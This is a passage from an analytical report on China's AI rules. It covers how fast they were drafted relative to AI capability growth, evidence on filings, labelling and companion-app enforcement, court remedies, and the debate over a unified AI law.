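Here *a* reflects the model's general ability, and *b* reflects how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which *p* is one half, so log₂(*t*) = *a*/*b*.

An invented model with *a* = 3 and *b* = 0.6, with *t* in minutes, has an *a*/*b* of 5 and so a time horizon of 2⁵, or 32 minutes. It would succeed on about 77 per cent of tasks that take a person eight minutes and 23 per cent of tasks that take a person a little over two hours. The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and the model usually finishes them much faster.

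In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days). The rate seems to have held for most of the period in question. In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had grown about sixfold over the previous nine months, which implies a doubling every 3.5 months.

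| Measure | Drafting time | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's synthetic media rules | 121 days | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
| China's companion rule | 200 days | 1.8 | 3.5 times |
| EU amendments to the AI Act | 250 days | 2.3 | 4.9 times |

Every drafting time known to the day is longer than one doubling takes at this rate, including the 126 days for China's generative AI rule. However, this result depends on recent growth. METR originally reported a long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months, and at that rate 200 days would span only about one doubling.

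The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more robust than any single model's score. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 per cent. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20.

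Equal numbers of doublings in AI time horizons do not always mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are nearly all about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

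Time horizons are a poor guide to the harm that most of these rules address. They are measured largely on programming tasks, and a model doesn't need to be able to program for a day to fake a photograph of a classmate. DeepNude could do that in 2019. Harm from deepfakes depends on how convincing the images are, how little they cost to make, how easily people can share them and how many victims there are. METR also finds that time horizons vary widely between fields. They were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve using a computer by sight than on software tasks.

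AI companions make the mismatch even clearer. Nguyen and Fithian put the time horizon of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, at four minutes. The conversations behind the first prominent American lawsuit over Character.AI took place in 2023 and early 2024, when the best public models could handle only tasks lasting minutes. A lonely teenager can become dependent on a chatbot that is bad at long tasks. Better measures would be how many children use such apps and for how many hours.

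Time horizons are a much more relevant measure for AI agents, because the risk grows with the length and complexity of the tasks an agent can do unsupervised. They were about an hour in March 2025, when a Chinese start-up released Manus, one of the first widely noticed general agents. By November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks. China had no binding rule aimed at agents by early December 2026, 21 months after Manus. Even counting from the excitement over OpenClaw in early 2026, the response lag was already longer than the 258 days for generative AI.

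### New rules and changes to old ones

Governments also differ in whether they write new rules or amend existing ones. The table counts the main binding measures since 2019, excluding drafts, corrections and technical standards.

| Place | New texts | Changes to existing texts |
|---|---|---|
| China | 8: audio and video, recommendation, deep synthesis, generative AI, facial recognition, labels, ethics review, companions | 1: Cybersecurity Law |
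| India | 0 | 1: IT Rules |
| South Korea | 1: AI Basic Act | 3: sexual crimes law (twice), election law |
| European Union | 2: AI Act, directive covering sexual deepfakes | 1: AI Act |
| California, Colorado and US Congress | 5: three California election laws, Colorado's 2024 law, Take It Down Act | 3: extension of California's first law, delay and then replacement of Colorado's |

China's single amendment was to a general statute. No ministry appears to have amended any of the eight AI rules.

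The CAC's generative AI measures already had an article requiring providers to guard against minors' excessive reliance on their services, and in 2025 the CAC could have expanded it instead of writing a separate rule on AI companions. IAPP attributes the 2026 additions to gaps in the earlier rules, which gave little guidance on ethics, agents or companions. Those gaps explain why officials wanted new duties but not why they put them in a new document.

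The CAC may have written a new rule instead of amending the generative AI measures because an amendment might have needed all seven signatories to agree again. A new rule let it work with a smaller and partly different group. According to Latham & Watkins, five bodies issued the companion rule, including the market regulator, which had not signed the measures.

Adding new rules is not obviously faster than amending existing ones, however. India amended its rules in 121 days, less than any of the five main Chinese rules took. The EU took 250 days to amend the AI Act, against almost 1,200 from the Act's proposal to its entry into force. Amendments tend to be narrower than the laws they change, so the comparison favours them, but it still suggests that China could have revised its rules without losing much time.

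Chinese regulators have been readier to rewrite the technical documents beneath the rules, as they did with the generative AI tests after 14 months.

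## Have China's rules been enforced, and have they changed behaviour?

China's AI rules can be judged by whether companies filed the required documents, whether they changed their behaviour, and whether fewer people were harmed. The filings are by far the best documented. There is least evidence that harm has fallen, and almost none for some rules.

### What 1,245 filings prove

By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services with the CAC and registered another 955 applications with its local offices, according to the CAC's (国家网信办) notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The table adds earlier totals from Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) and two reports by the business outlet Yicai (第一财经), *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*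 (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 346 | Not given |
| 30 June 2025 | 439 | 233 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Filings nearly tripled in 16 months, while registrations, the lighter route for apps built on someone else's filed model, quadrupled. New filings have lately been steady, at 120 in May and June 2026, 124 in July and August and 133 in September and October. New registrations rose from 68 to 133 to 224 over the same periods. Businesses are probably building more apps on other companies' models, but local offices may also be catching up with apps that were already running.

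A filing shows that a provider prepared a safety assessment and that the regulator accepted it, but it is much weaker evidence of how the service behaves a year later. Only one service changed its filed details in September and October 2026, although Chinese developers often replace their models. Either most replacements do not count as changes or companies seldom report them.

The share of public services that have filed is also unknown, because nobody has published a count of those that never did. The totals presumably still include services that have closed, because each new total equals the old one plus the new filings.

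Some companies also had a financial reason to register their algorithms. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers subsidies of up to one million yuan (about 140,000 US dollars) for each algorithm a company registers. The subsidies are for entries in the older algorithm registry, which is separate from the filings in the table and much larger. By November 2025, three-quarters of the organisations in that registry had entered a single algorithm, while Tencent had entered 33 and ByteDance 23.

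### The Chinese and British registers

Pi and colleagues compared the Chinese system with Britain's register of algorithmic tools used by public bodies. They read the official texts, guidance and templates for both, then analysed the published entries.

| | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who must register | Mainly private companies with services for the public | Central government departments and some other public bodies |
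| Official review | Regulators check submissions | None |
| If an organisation does not register | It may be unable to launch, or may have to withdraw its service | No formal consequence |
| What the public can read | A short summary, in Word documents | Detailed entries in a searchable database |
| Entries in 2025 | 5,822 | About 80 |

British entries give more detail, but nobody is required to keep them accurate. In 2022 two English police forces published an entry for a tool that grades the risk of further domestic abuse. They described its data sources and 46 risk factors, and promised an impact assessment before the tool went into use. By 2025 they had not added the assessment or updated the entry, although other sources showed that they had put the tool on hold.

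Outsiders learn little from a single entry in China's registry, but the entries together show who is building what. DeepSeek first appeared in June 2024, seven months before its model became famous. Officials presumably learn more, since they also see the unpublished documents.

Pi and colleagues compared the design of the two registers but did not assess whether either works, and they could not observe how Chinese officials verify what companies submit. For large models, companies also go through rounds of consultation and testing with local CAC offices, a practice that has no explicit legal basis. Qian (2026), in *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, a study for the Oxford China Policy Lab, adds that provincial offices differ in rigour, so a filing number may reflect a thorough review in one province and a light one in another.

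### How generators apply the label

The labelling rule gives better evidence of how platforms behave, because anyone can test an app by uploading a picture. Qian studied the rule's first ten months, from September 2025 to June 2026, using official announcements, company policies and her own checks of apps.

Generators do label their output, but they vary in how easily a user can get the clean copy, without a visible mark, that the rule allows on request. Three ByteDance products handle this differently:

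- Dramart, a tool for making short dramas, directs users to the clean version with an explanation of their legal duties.
- Dreamina, an image and video generator, gives free users marked output and paying users unmarked output.
- Seedance 2.0, in its overseas version, leaves the visible mark off by default. It does not have to follow Chinese rules, but people in China can reach it through a VPN.

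Dreamina's pricing is lawful as long as ByteDance handles the user agreements and records properly, but it lets customers pay to avoid a safeguard. Some AI companies also offer watermark removers that work on their own generators' marks, though Qian could not tell whether this was deliberate.

### Ten minutes to detect, a few yuan to evade

In June 2026 a reporter for the *Southern Metropolis Daily* used AI to generate several sets of pictures of handmade jewellery and posted them on a number of social platforms without declaring that AI had made them (尹, 2026, *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险*). Every platform marked them as AI-generated within ten minutes.

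She then ran the same pictures through tools that promise to remove AI labels, two bought on a second-hand marketplace and one in a subscription app. Most such tools on the marketplace cost between one and ten yuan (at most about 1.40 dollars). When she posted the treated pictures, the platforms no longer labelled them, even one that had carried a visible AI watermark. Within days the invented jewellery shop had several new followers, and someone asked how to buy the earrings.

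The untreated pictures serve as a control, so the tools almost certainly caused the difference. But the test covered only one kind of still image on a few platforms. It included no genuine photographs, so it could not measure how often platforms mislabel human work.

The tools rewrite the metadata, and some also roughen the image so that it looks less like a generator's smooth output. Experts told 尹 that this is crude, and that a proper digital watermark or the standard's reserved security field could expose it. But platforms mostly screen the metadata, because analysing every picture in depth would take too much computing power and slow uploads.

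Qian's study shows how much content there is to review. Rednote, a social platform, receives more than nine million posts a day. Reviewing each for ten seconds would take 25,000 hours, or more than 3,100 people working eight-hour shifts. In total, Chinese internet users upload over 130 million videos a day.

Software that analyses the content itself is unreliable. Commercial detectors that scored 91 per cent on wholly AI-made images fell to 55 per cent when AI had altered only part of a real one. Others' scores fell by up to 40 percentage points on images from an unfamiliar generator. In February 2026 a researcher for ChinaTalk found many unlabelled AI videos on Rednote. Qian still found many there and on WeChat in early June, after another official campaign had begun.

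### Human work with an AI label

Platforms also mislabel human work as AI-generated. Rednote and Weibo users complain of AI labels on posts they wrote themselves, often ones that followed a popular template. Digital artists have started livestreaming their drawing to prove that they did it themselves.

A hypothetical example shows how a platform that reduces wrong labels can miss more AI posts. Suppose a million posts arrive in a day with no hidden label and no declaration, and AI made 50,000 of them. The detector catches 80 per cent of the AI posts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the human ones. It labels 40,000 posts correctly and 19,000 wrongly, so almost a third of its labels are mistakes. The platform then makes the detector more cautious, so that it wrongly flags only 0.5 per cent of human posts but catches only half of the AI ones. Wrong labels fall to 4,750, but the number of unmarked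 AI posts rises from 10,000 to 25,000.

China's mandatory standard fixes the height of the characters in a visible label but sets no limit on how often platforms may mistake human work for AI content or miss AI content. Qian reports that the regulator's guidance on detection is voluntary and vague. Platforms choose the trade-off between the two errors themselves, and people harmed by it have few remedies. CCTV News' *原创内容被判“AI生成未标识” 用户把平台告了* (2026) reports that the Beijing Internet Court heard a claim from a user whose platform had treated original work as unlabelled AI content. A platform that decides, even wrongly, that a post breaks the labelling rule can show it to fewer people, remove it or restrict the account.

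Commercial interest seems to explain much of how hard each platform tries. From January to April 2026, Rednote dealt with more than a million cases of AI-related misconduct, far more than the labelling rule requires. However, about 800,000 of these were automated accounts, and nearly 150,000 were fake posts. Rednote sells itself as a place to meet real people, and automated accounts threaten that whether or not they label their pictures. The total is therefore good evidence that Rednote enforces its own policy, but rather weak evidence about the labelling rule.

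### Feeds, prices and delivery riders

The recommendation rule has been in force longest, but its effects are the hardest to find. For example, neither the CAC nor the big platforms appear to publish how many users switch off personalised feeds. Companies filing an algorithm tell the regulator about their personalisation controls and monthly active users, according to Pi and colleagues, but the fields the study lists do not include how many people use the off switch.

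Price discrimination is hard to detect from outside the platform. A tester might find a hotel room at 430 yuan on an old account and 400 on a new one. The app may be exploiting a loyal customer, or it may be giving a newcomer a discount, or the cheaper rooms may have sold out between the two searches. Hundreds of simultaneous paired searches would help distinguish these explanations. The platform's pricing records would settle the question, but only regulators can demand them.

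In November 2024 the CAC and three other agencies opened a campaign against abuses of algorithms. Its targets included price discrimination, feeds that trap users in narrow content and excessive pressure on delivery riders. The rule had already covered all three for more than two and a half years, so officials evidently did not think it had solved these problems.

The strongest evidence that behaviour changed comes from food delivery. Around the time of the campaign, the delivery company Meituan began to log riders off after 12 hours' work, and it promised to end fines for late deliveries by the end of 2025. These changes to the algorithm's incentives are roughly what the rule's article on workers called for, but they came after years of bad publicity and direct pressure from regulators. Meituan also had a commercial reason to improve its terms, because its rival JD.com entered food delivery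 in early 2025 and offered full-time riders social insurance. The article may have given officials a provision to cite, but it is hard to credit it with more. A promise to end fines also does not show whether riders' hourly pay rose or accidents fell.

### The companions that disappeared

The companion rule produced the most visible change in behaviour. Within about six weeks, three of China's largest technology companies withdrew features that let people create their own AI characters.

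| App | What the company withdrew | Date | What users could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | A similar character feature | June 2026 | Not reported |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Humanlike and user-made agents, then all other agents | 10 and 15 July | Whatever they copied or exported beforehand |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | All custom agents | 15 July | Old chats, to view and export until 15 October |

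The details come from Stanciuc's *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026) and Chen's *Are we human?* (2026). "Agent" here mostly means a chatbot with a fixed character, unlike the agents that book travel or write software. The withdrawals affected much more than romantic chatbots, because the same features had also let people set up tutors and named assistants.

ByteDance told users only that it was making "product function adjustments", but the rule is the obvious explanation because Doubao's feature closed on the day the rule took effect. To prepare companies for the rule, the CAC's Shanghai office had briefed nearly a hundred platforms and pressed them to verify minors' identities and prevent emotional dependence, according to *豆包、千问：7月15日，智能体功能将下线* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报.

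The rule did not require companies to close the feature to adults. But its standard had not yet been issued, and analysts quoted by Yicai said that a general chatbot with vast numbers of user-made characters could not review them all. Some users asked why the companies had not just checked identities or charged for the service. ByteDance kept characters on a separate app, Maoxiang, and on Coze, its tool for building agents, which looks more like moving a legal risk to a smaller product than leaving the business.

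### What users lost, and where they went

Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that Doubao users had created more than eight million agents by May 2024, when the app had 26 million monthly users. By June 2026 the app had 382 million monthly users, but ByteDance had not published a newer count of agents, so it is unknown how many agents people lost.

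Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate, had talked to a character based on a video game for about two years, at one stage for more than five hours a day. She credited him with pulling her out of self-doubt and compared the closure to a break-up. Another user, Chen, had modelled an agent on her former boyfriend, even using recordings of his voice, and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. She said this had become an addiction and had made her cling to the past, but she was still grief-stricken when it ended.

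Moving was difficult because Doubao and Maoxiang do not share servers. Users could carry over a character's description and old messages, but many doubted that it would be the same character. Chen tried Maoxiang, then paid to build another copy on a different platform, and found that neither was the same.

*Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes people who deleted the apps in protest, loaded their chat histories into other apps or urged others to call the authorities. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, doubted that the rule would slow the companion business much, because companies were working on alternatives.

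Some use has clearly moved, but nobody has published figures for how much. The reports rely on interviews with a few people who were upset enough to talk to journalists, so they would not include users who stopped without minding much. Among the 133 services that completed filing in September and October 2026, the CAC counted only one companion service. More may be operating, since older companion apps may have filed under the general heading before the rule existed.

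### Campaigns and penalties

Chinese regulators enforce these rules largely through campaigns lasting a few months. Officials announce targets, platforms clean up, and the authorities publish totals. The CAC runs a series called Qinglang ("clean and bright"), which mainly checks whether companies have filed, whether they label, and whether app stores carry services that do neither. The police run a parallel series, Jingwang ("cleaning the web"), aimed at individuals who use AI to spread false news. They issue warnings, summon people for questioning and impose penalties. It is unclear how the two bodies pass cases to each other, and police researchers have written that the two mandates overlap.

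A CAC campaign that began in April 2025 cleared 960,000 items of problem content in two months. Qian compares this with the 130 million videos that people upload in one day and concludes that the campaign dealt with very little of the problem. The comparison is a little unfair, because most of those videos broke no rule. More importantly, the campaign's first phase ended before the labelling rule took effect, so its total cannot be used to judge whether anyone obeyed that rule.

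In June 2026 the Shanghai office announced that the first phase of a new campaign on AI applications had taken down more than 14,000 agents that broke the rules. Those singled out included MiniMax, a Shanghai AI company that had been removing agents that undressed people in photographs or promoted gambling. 尹 reports that tools for removing AI labels were also on the official list of targets that summer, but shoppers could still find dozens of them with a simple search.

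Like South Korea's counts of deleted deepfakes, these totals rise when officials look harder. They also count removals and include no fines. A company that can delete bad agents on request without being fined has little reason to prevent new ones, unless it fears a harsher penalty. Companies in China often do, because the same regulator can suspend their services or delay their next filings. Qian thinks regulators tolerate a certain level of non-compliance and use each campaign to remind companies that they are watching. If so, repeated campaigns are the normal method of control rather than a sign that earlier ones failed, and it is hard to say what would count as failure.

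### Faces and voices in court

Courts have produced the clearest remedies for individual victims. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actor who had found an AI copy of her voice on sale. She had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which passed the recordings to a software company that used them to build a text-to-speech product. The court held that her rights extended to an AI voice that listeners could recognise as hers, and that permission to use the recordings did not include permission to clone her voice. It awarded her 250,000 yuan (about 35,000 dollars).

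In the face-swapping cases, an app had used performers' videos as templates into which customers could put their own faces. The court found that the app had not infringed the performers' rights in their likeness, because viewers could no longer recognise them once their faces had been replaced. But the app had to detect and process each performer's face to replace it, and doing so without consent breached the law on personal information.

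The few court judgments show that people whose face or voice is copied without permission can seek compensation if they can identify the company responsible. The AI rules themselves do not provide this remedy, and it does not help someone whose cloned voice is used in an anonymous scam. There are too few judgments to show how common unauthorised copying is.

### Has anyone been harmed less?

The labelling rule is meant to stop people mistaking synthetic content for real. In October 2026 the *Workers' Daily* described videos in which an AI-generated boy called "Xiaohai" wept about poverty and life with a single parent. Older viewers bought goods to help him, and one took a train alone to visit him. The newspaper asked in its headline why an "AI-generated" label still could not stop false information.

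An AI label can fail even when everyone has obeyed the rule. Viewers may not notice small characters at the edge of a moving picture, may not know what they mean, or may read them only after the story has had its effect. Regulators count labels, which doesn't show whether the labels kept viewers from making bad purchases. Other sellers leave the label off. In August 2026, *China Consumer News* complained of advertisements in which household appliances sucked up viruses and an invented company chairman promised results, and argued that hiding the AI label was a deliberate part of the business.

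None of this proves that the rule has failed, since nobody knows how many people such videos would have deceived without it. A researcher could test the effect of labels fairly cheaply by showing some viewers a labelled clip and others the same clip unlabelled, then asking what they believed and whether they would buy. Platforms could run that test on a very large scale, but none appears to have published the results of one.

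The withdrawal of AI companions created an unusual chance to measure harm, because millions of Doubao users lost the feature on a single day while people on other apps kept theirs. Comparing the two groups' sleep, loneliness and time spent with friends before and after 15 July would show whether losing a companion helped or hurt heavy users. The interviews give mixed evidence. Li believed the companion she lost had made her more confident, while Chen called hers an addiction but then paid to get it back.

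## What has fast rulemaking cost?

Critics say that China's fast rules hold back its developers, overlap with one another and contain mistakes that longer consultation would have caught. They also say that regulators can work this fast only because courts and voters cannot stop them, and that much of the speed serves censorship. American politicians worry most about the harm to developers, but the evidence for it is thin, and much weaker than the evidence of political control.

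### Did the rules hold back Chinese developers?

American opponents of AI regulation often argue that it would let China win. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, replies that China had the world's most burdensome AI rules during the four years in which its companies largely caught up. When the generative AI measures took effect in August 2023, the best Chinese models were far behind American ones and seemed likely to fall further behind. By early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model good enough to reduce the value of American technology stocks by hundreds of billions of dollars. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in 13 months.

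Strict rules and rapid progress can therefore coexist. Sheehan does not argue that the rules caused the progress, and nobody knows how far DeepSeek or Alibaba would have got without them. Performance scores are also a poor guide to any harm the rules did, because the generative AI measures exempt unreleased models. The harm would show up in products, such as chatbots that launched late or were never built.

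Catching up is also easier than leading. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a 2026 discussion among China specialists, says that Chinese laboratories partly "distil" American models, training their own models on a stronger model's answers. They could do this under heavy or light rules. The same contributor thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is widening again. Sheehan agrees that American companies have regained some of their advantage and credits their greater capital and computing power. If those matter most, regulation has a small effect in either direction, and comparing each country's leaders in AI will not reveal it.

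Sheehan reports that some companies waited several months for approval, while others looked at the requirements and turned from generative AI to industrial uses. Shortly before the measures took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the financial cost. Sheehan adds that enforcement has become far more streamlined as officials have learned how the technology works, so companies may now face shorter delays.

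### Strict about politics, lenient about the rest

Law professor Angela Zhang, who doubted that the companion rule would slow the business, thinks China's AI rules were never very strict. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she argues that the generative AI measures offer the public little protection and mostly repeat existing law. For example, they forbid providers to infringe intellectual property when training a model but do not define infringement, which leaves the hardest question to judges and legislators.

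In her account, the measures worked mainly as a signal. A crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022 had cut their market value by more than a trillion dollars, and by 2023 the economy was weak. Seven agencies then signed a softened text that called for a tolerant approach. This signaled to investors that supporters of AI development had won the argument inside government, and to officials and judges that they should be lenient. The state had its own reasons for leniency, since it invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products.

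If she is right, Sheehan's example helps American supporters of regulation less than it seems to. China has been strict about political content and pre-release testing, but lenient about privacy, copyright and discrimination, which matter more in American debates. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) also describes enforcement as relatively lax, with start-ups escaping attention unless they have a large public presence.

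Zhang wrote before the labelling and companion rules, and officials have become more active since. In July 2026 the CAC said that the first phase of a national campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million illegal items, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Companies also cannot count on leniency lasting. The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech* reports that Zhang describes a cycle in which regulators relax, suddenly crack down and relax again.

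Leniency also does harm, for example to users whose data a company misuses to gain an advantage. In a 2023 commentary, Zhang warned that failing to protect citizens could hurt productivity in the long run, and that shielding large companies from accountability could entrench them and stifle innovation.

### One chatbot and six rules

Suppose a company trains its own model and launches an app with a character called Lin, who speaks in a synthetic voice, remembers what users tell her and chats with them every evening. The app also suggests other characters and lets users share recordings. The table lists the company's main duties, based on the rules described in earlier sections and on Han Kun's guide.

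| What the company must do | Rules that require it |
|---|---|
| *Before launch* | |
| Have an ethics committee review the project | Ethics review |
| Record where the training data came from and who owns the rights | Generative AI |
| Test the model and file the service | Generative AI |
| File its algorithms in the registry | Recommendation, deep synthesis, generative AI |
| Assess security | Recommendation, deep synthesis, generative AI, companions |
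| Show app stores its filings and labelling materials | Deep synthesis, labels |
| *When people sign up* | |
| Sign a service agreement | Generative AI |
| Verify identity before users publish anything | Deep synthesis |
| Protect minors | Recommendation, generative AI, companions |
| Offer an off switch for personalised suggestions | Recommendation |
| *During use* | |
| Make clear that Lin is artificial | Deep synthesis, labels, companions |
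| Put a hidden label in every generated file | Labels |
| Prompt for separate consent if a user copies a real person's voice | Deep synthesis |
| Remind users of the time after two hours | Companions |
| Help users in danger and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Companions |
| Act on illegal content and report it | Deep synthesis, generative AI |
| Get separate consent to train on sensitive chats | Companions |
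| Assess security again at a million registered or 100,000 monthly users | Companions |

Four rules require a security assessment. Three protect minors, but in different ways. For example, the recommendation rule provides for a special mode for minors, while the companion rule bans virtual partners for them. If Lin were given an animated face, the draft on virtual humans would also require a sign reading "digital human" for as long as she was on screen.

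These duties mostly repeat one another and seldom conflict, so the main burden is paperwork, which falls hardest on small companies. In a hypothetical case where the filings and assessments take six people three months, that is 7.5 per cent of a year's work for a start-up with 20 staff, but 0.15 per cent for a division of 1,000 people. Lax enforcement against small companies may offset some of this burden, but it also leaves them unsure whether anyone will enforce the rules next year.

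Regulators have begun to remove some duplication. According to Han Kun's guide, a company may skip the second ethics review by experts for a high-risk project if it has already completed a filing under the earlier AI rules that included an ethics review. This is the only such shortcut in the guide. A single form for all four security assessments would probably save companies more.

Overlap can also be useful, because a narrow rule can address a harm that a general statute might miss. A University of Cologne blog points out that Chinese regulators now treat emotional dependence as a separate risk. A single statute would not remove overlap either. In Europe, Lin's developer would have to follow the AI Act and data protection law, and also the Digital Services Act if the app ran on a very large platform.

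### Do dropped clauses show that consultation is too short?

The CAC's drafts required chatbots to be truthful, set a three-month deadline for retraining, and required a human to take over conversations with suicidal users. The CAC dropped all three requirements from the final rules. Critics can cite them as proof that it publishes rules before thinking them through, while supporters can reply that a month of comments is enough, since the requirements were removed before any company had to follow them.

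Dropped clauses are weak evidence for either side, because somebody caught those mistakes. The harm from haste comes from mistakes that survive into the final text. The companion rule doesn't define its test of "continuous" emotional interaction. That is probably one such mistake, and it may help explain why several large companies closed more than the rule required. The CAC also added fines after the comment period, so outsiders had no chance to object to them.

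The CAC has sometimes corrected a mistake in a rule after companies had begun working under it. In September 2023, after complaints from businesses, it proposed relaxing its restrictions on sending data abroad. Most companies would no longer need a government security assessment for ordinary transfers, and many could assess themselves.

Slower rulemaking would not necessarily produce better rules. China's E-Commerce Law went through the national legislature, the slowest route. Its first draft had eight detailed provisions on protecting data, but Angela Zhang reports that most disappeared from later versions after intensive lobbying by technology companies. Chinese regulators rarely explain why they drop a clause, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether they were correcting a mistake or yielding to lobbying. Publishing reasons for each major change would help and add little time.

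### Censorship as a purpose and a cost

Political control was a purpose of these rules from the start. Sheehan says the main goal of the generative AI measures was to keep public models within China's extensive information controls. The test questions cover subverting state power as well as age discrimination.

Angela Zhang explains this partly by the CAC's history. Its predecessor belonged to the party's propaganda department, and the CAC's authority comes from a commission that Xi chairs. The CAC required security assessments for new features of online news services in 2017 and for services that could influence public opinion in 2018, and later extended them to algorithms and chatbots. This background made the CAC likely to treat a chatbot as a publisher.

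Ethics review now brings the political purpose into laboratories too. The introduction to CSET's translation of the draft ethics rule, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, says committees must confirm that technology does not undermine "the Communist Party-led social order". Under the final measures, algorithms that can steer public thinking need a second review by experts.

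The harm to users is hard to measure. Developers train Chinese chatbots to give acceptable answers about political events, and a user may take such an answer for a neutral summary. One ChinaFile contributor notes that Chinese internet rules serve repression but also address real social ills, and people of any political view benefit when a platform removes a fake advertisement. But the same filings, keyword lists and penalties serve both purposes. Chinese courts are unlikely to separate the two because, as Zhang describes it, courts tend to show loyalty by acting on the leadership's signals.

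Weak checks on regulators can hurt companies as well. On 2 November 2020, four Chinese financial regulators published draft rules on small online loans. The next day the payments company Ant Group had to suspend what would have been the largest share offering in history. American and European regulators could hardly have moved so fast, because legislatures and courts constrain them. Zhang thinks the unpredictability frightened investors and deterred people from starting consumer technology businesses, and the softer AI measures of 2023 were partly an attempt to win them back.

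### What could work under courts and an elected legislature?

India and South Korea have shown that a government can write narrow rules quickly without China's political system. Both made mistakes or left gaps, but people there can challenge the government in public and in court.

Reusing a registry and putting the technical detail in standards would also work in a democracy. A registry could work better there, because officials could publish more of what companies file and journalists could check it. Sheehan recommends regular contact between regulators and developers, and he cites American officials who already work with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models for security risks. Regular contact risks leading regulators to see problems as the companies do, so regulators should publish the results of their meetings where security allows.

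An American court would almost certainly reject pass marks for political answers. It would also have trouble with a duty that applies only to services with "public opinion properties", a phrase the rules do not define. A judge found California's much more specific election law too vague. Requiring approval before a chatbot can speak to the public would raise similar objections, although a duty to file facts about the chatbot's safety tests would be easier to defend.

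### Should China have one AI law?

Chinese scholars have debated these costs mainly by asking whether a general statute should replace or supplement the narrow rules. Phoebe Zhang (2026) reports in *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws* that the growing number of AI cases in court has strengthened calls for such a statute.

Three groups of legal scholars had written model laws by spring 2026. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published the first in August 2023, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law followed with a draft in 2024, which CSET translated as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2024). A group at Nanjing University released the third in April 2026. According to AI Safety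 in China, it is 13 pages long, compared with about 30 for each of the others, and leaves the detail to ministries. Zhejiang University added a fourth in October.

The drafts differ most on who pays for harm. Suppose a fraudster uses a voice app, built on another company's model, to steal 100,000 yuan and then vanishes. ChinaFile's comparison suggests three different results:

- *China University of Political Science and Law.* The model's developer is fully liable alongside the app's operator if it knew or should have known of the misuse. Open-source developers are exempt.
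- *Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.* The app's operator has to disprove its responsibility. The developer is liable for specific failures, such as inadequate safety testing.
- *Nanjing University.* A court divides the loss according to fault, control and contribution to the harm. It might assign 60,000 yuan to the operator and 40,000 to the developer.

The Academy's draft also covers matters that the narrow rules have missed. Providers of AI agents would have to let users withdraw an agent's authority and stop what it is doing. A company that retaliated against an employee for reporting safety concerns would face a penalty of at least 12 months' wages. Developers could train models on published works without permission if they paid for them and let authors opt out.

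The Nanjing draft would limit the government itself, whereas the existing AI rules mainly target companies. It would ban "large-scale unlawful surveillance", although the word "unlawful" means the state could still authorise surveillance by law. A short statute like this would give the ministries' rules a firmer legal basis, but Lin's developer would still have to follow the same rules.

*人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a collection of essays by legal scholars, reports that most Chinese legal scholars then wanted faster legislation. Opposition has since become easier to find. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law and that a systematic one was "not advisable", because it would be too rigid for a technology that changes so quickly. The essay *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* (2026) warns that early, strict and comprehensive regulation treats AI as uniform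 and lets anxiety about risk dominate.

Others want a general law, but later. Zhang Linghan, who defended China's fast, targeted rules, sees them as a step towards a comprehensive law. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the newspaper *Legal Daily* that the right time depends on how well legislators understand AI's development, its uses in industry and the existing regulation. But AI may keep changing too quickly for them to understand it well enough. Zhi also wants to move the rules on filing, transparency and security assessment into higher-ranking law, which would make them harder for companies to ignore but slower for officials to change.

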